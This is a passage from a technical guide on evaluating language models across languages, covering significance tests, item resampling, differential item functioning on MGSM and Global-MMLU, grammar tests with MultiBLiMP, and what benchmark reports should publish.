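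The method can't detect a bias that all judges share equally. If every judge scored Swahili 5 points too low, the subtraction would leave the error in place, and only human grades or another trusted reference could reveal it. Applying the same correction to the models under test would also be a mistake. If one model really is better than the others at Hindi, the correction would remove its advantage.

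### How much of the difference could be noise

A score of 90% on 250 items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{250}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

so the model's true accuracy on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. In the Telugu example, the two scores come from the same problems, and the 208 problems with the same outcome in both languages say nothing about which language is harder. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If the language made no difference, about half of them should be losses and half gains. The statistic is

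$$\frac{(30 - 12)^2}{30 + 12} = \frac{324}{42} \approx 7.7$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and one of 7.7 or more about 0.55% of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. With the 11 faulty problems removed, the statistic falls to (19 − 12)² / 31, or about 1.6, which could easily occur by chance.

The same test works for unreadable replies. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used it on matched Chinese and English questionnaire items to see whether models gave a valid answer more often in one language.

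#### Testing many languages

With ten target languages, a 5% threshold produces at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Telugu result, at 0.55%, would just miss the corrected threshold of 0.5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the ten probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5% and so on. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding. If Telugu had the second-smallest probability, it would pass. The method limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. That is suitable for a first search for languages that need checking, but a public claim about one language needs stronger evidence.

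The ten gaps all use the same English answers, so they aren't independent. If the model did unusually well in the English run by chance, all ten gaps would be too large.

#### Resampling by item

Resampling accounts for this dependence and works for almost any measure. A program draws 250 items at random from the 250 in the test, allowing repeats. It keeps the answers to each drawn item from all models and in all languages together, and recalculates the gap from this sample. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the gap.

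Thellmann and colleagues resampled this way because eight models had answered the same items in several languages. Treating the 4,993 answers as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were. To support a claim about how models in general would rank, the program should resample models instead, as *Gold vs. Translation* did with its 29 models.

A change in ranking needs its own test, as the Hindi example shows. Suppose it also had 250 items, and that when the instructions change, Model A loses 30 items and gains 5, while Model B loses 12 and gains 7. The effect on A is 8 points larger than the effect on B, with a standard error of about 2.9 points if the two models' changes are independent, so the difference is probably real. But if the two models have different outcomes on a fifth of the items, each lead has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A's 5-point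 lead before the change and B's 3-point lead after it could both be noise. The data would show that the instructions affect the models differently, but not that the ranking reverses. Mahmood and colleagues counted a reversal only when the evidence for both leads was strong enough.

### Finding items that are unusually hard in one language

A model that is weaker in Telugu should fail more Telugu items. Differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, checks whether an item is harder in one language for models of equal overall ability.

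A common version is the Mantel–Haenszel test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used it on a safety benchmark by sorting models into three ability bands and comparing groups of models within each band. For a multilingual benchmark, the bands can come from each model's score on the other items in the same language. Here is an invented result for one item and 100 models:

| Score on the other items | Solved the item in English | Solved it in Telugu |
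|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 50–80% | 21 of 35 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Over 80% | 40 of 45 (89%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| All models | 67 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

The drop from 67 to 41 is partly due to the models being weaker in Telugu, which puts more of them in the lowest band. If the models in each band had solved the Telugu item as often as the English one, about 57 would have solved it. So about 10 of the 26 points come from the models' lower overall scores in Telugu and the other 16 from this item.

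The test combines the bands into one odds ratio. In band s, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of models that were right and wrong in English, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same numbers in Telugu, and $N_s$ the total. Then

$$OR = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s} = \frac{13.8}{5.9} \approx 2.4$$

Among models with similar overall scores, the odds of solving this item are about 2.4 times as high in English as in Telugu. A ratio of 1 would mean the item was no harder in Telugu than expected from the models' overall scores.

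#### MGSM and Global-MMLU

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, searched for such items in November 2026 with about 100 open models of under 20 billion parameters. They used MGSM in 11 languages and 400 items from Global-MMLU in seven. Instead of bands, they used a formula in which a model's chance of solving an item depends on its ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

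$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Item difficulties can't be compared directly between languages, because all items may look harder in Telugu if the models are weaker in it. Dhar and colleagues therefore put English and each other language on the same scale using anchor items, the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

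On average, 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the Global-MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For a model with a 50% chance of solving one of these items, the difference typically changed that chance by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of such items on Global-MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%.

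Not all of these items contain translation errors. Excluding the anchors, 48% of MGSM is about 90 items per language, far more than the MGSM correction suggests are faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 93.6% to 100% on the corrected German questions, a gain of only 16 items. An item can also be unusually hard in Swahili because it contains a word that small models rarely saw in training, which would be a real weakness in the model. The method is best for choosing which items a speaker of the language should read first.

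Dhar and colleagues also found that the difficulty of science and medical items was more consistent across languages than that of other subjects. This matters for builders who shorten a test by picking the most informative items in one language. When the researchers picked half the items by difficulty in one language and used them to rank new models in another, the rankings typically correlated with those from the full test at 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global-MMLU. More complicated selection rules lowered the Global-MMLU correlation to as little as 0.73.

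#### Why the method needs many models and items

With 100 models, half of which solve an item, the difference between two languages has a standard error of about 7 points, so a shift of 14 points is just detectable. With 10 models, the standard error is about 22 points, and only shifts of about 45 points or more are detectable. Even 100 models may provide less information than 100 independent ones would, because many small open models are versions of the same few originals and tend to make the same mistakes. Leading models add little on an easy test like MGSM, since they solve nearly every item in every language.

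A test with few items gives poor ability estimates and has few anchors. A 30-item test would have only seven or eight anchors, and one mistranslated anchor could distort the results for the other items.

The method also misses any fault that affects all items alike. If the scoring program failed to count a random 10% of correct Telugu answers, the models would appear worse at Telugu, and no item would stand out. Rescoring the saved replies would reveal this fault, so item statistics can't replace experiments that change the scoring or the instructions.

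### Testing grammar with almost no instruction

If the gap persists after all these changes, it helps to test the model's knowledge of the language with as few other demands as possible. One option is MultiBLiMP, the grammar test that Chen and Jumelet used in their October 2026 comparison of English and native cues in 101 languages. It has 121,305 pairs of sentences, and one sentence in each pair breaks a rule of agreement, as in "The points system act as a guide" instead of "acts". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. It doesn't have to follow an instruction or write an answer, so there can be no answer extraction errors. The pairs come from collections of annotated text, so the sentences aren't translations from English.

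The language of the cue made little difference on average, but the amount of training text mattered a lot. For the largest base model in each of six families, average accuracy without a cue was 97.9% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least. Guessing would score 50%. English instructions can't have caused this gap, since the prompts had no cue. Some of the gap may still come from the test, because the languages with the least text have fewer test pairs and include ancient ones such as Gothic and Hittite.

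The comparison of cues is less certain in those languages. Gemini translated the cues and Claude checked them. In 13 of the 36 languages, the native cue was a substitute rather than a full translation. Chen and Jumelet report that these substitutes lowered the average for native cues, so native cues might show a larger advantage with good translations.

Chen and Jumelet also compared each base model's answers with those of the version trained to follow instructions. For Gemma 4 31B, 14.5% of the pairs changed from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. Of the pairs that the base model got right, the trained version got 8.0% wrong in the languages with the most text and 25.4% wrong in those with the least. Part of this loss may come from the format, because the base model received plain sentences and the trained version received them inside its usual chat template.

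Someone investigating a gap can use such a test to check the main benchmark. If a model barely beats guessing on Amharic grammar, its low score on an Amharic exam is probably not just an artefact. If it gets 95% of the grammar questions right, the instructions, the translation and the model's knowledge of the subject become more likely causes. But grammatical agreement is only a small part of knowing a language, and many commercial services don't provide the probabilities the test requires. The sentences also differ between languages, so a difference of a few points between Amharic and English would mean little.

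### What a report should include

Readers can check for artefacts only if they know how the test worked. The exact prompt in every language is the most useful thing to publish. Poelman and de Lhoneux could find the grammatical error in AfriMMLU's prompt because the prompt was public.

*GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that can make this testing easier. It covers 22 benchmarks and more than 1,500 languages, although for most of those languages the only material is a set of Bible verses sorted by topic. Users can choose one prompt language for the whole test or a separate prompt for each target language. A built-in tool uses Microsoft Translator to translate prompts into more than 130 languages.

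Luo and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on translation tasks, using prompts in English, Chinese, Finnish or the language of the source text. They compared Llama 2 7B with EMMA-500, a version trained on many more languages. EMMA-500 did better for most language pairs, and its lead was larger when the prompts were not in English. A test with only English prompts would therefore have understated its advantage.

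If GlotEval has no prompt in a language, it uses the English one. A run with "native" prompts could therefore use English prompts for the low-resource languages where prompt language may matter most. The toolkit can save every prompt, reply and score to a file, so users can check for this. They should also have a speaker of the language read the machine-translated prompts.

A report should give results for both English and native-language instructions, or at least say which it used for each test. Zhang and colleagues state that the main results in *P-MMEVAL* use English instructions for most tests and native-language ones for coding, translation and instruction following. Without that information, a reader might attribute a difference between tests to the models when it came from the instruction language.

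Scores for each language are as important as the average. In the original MGSM results, Gemma 3 27B averaged 84.4% over the ten languages other than English, and Gemma 3 12B averaged 83.8%. These averages don't show that the larger model scored only 45.2% in Bengali, or that Bengali digits caused the low score.

The translation method matters because several versions of the same English test are in use. Besides EU20 and Global-MMLU, Barth and Rehm describe OpenAI's MMMLU, translated by professionals, and OKAPI, a collection translated by ChatGPT. "MMLU in German" could refer to any of them. An error rate also needs a definition, because the result can depend heavily on how errors are counted. Barth and Rehm cite rates of up to 2.3% for EU20, based on a manual check of suspicious items, while a later check of a sample using GPT-5.2 found a rate of 63%.

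Results tables should have a separate column for answers that could not be extracted. In *P-MMEVAL*, Llama 3.2 scored slightly lower with 3 billion parameters than with 1 billion, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to failures to extract the answers. Counting these failures in each language would show how far to trust the other scores.

AI companies' own reports leave some of these questions open. The reports on Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all give MGSM scores, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* points out that there is no standard way to extract the answers. Two companies' scores may therefore differ because of their scoring programs. Anthropic's multilingual page gives each language's score only as a percentage of the English score, so 87% for Yoruba could mean 78% in Yoruba and 90% in English, or 70% and 80%. Publishing both scores would remove this ambiguity, and publishing the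 result for every item would let others run the paired tests.
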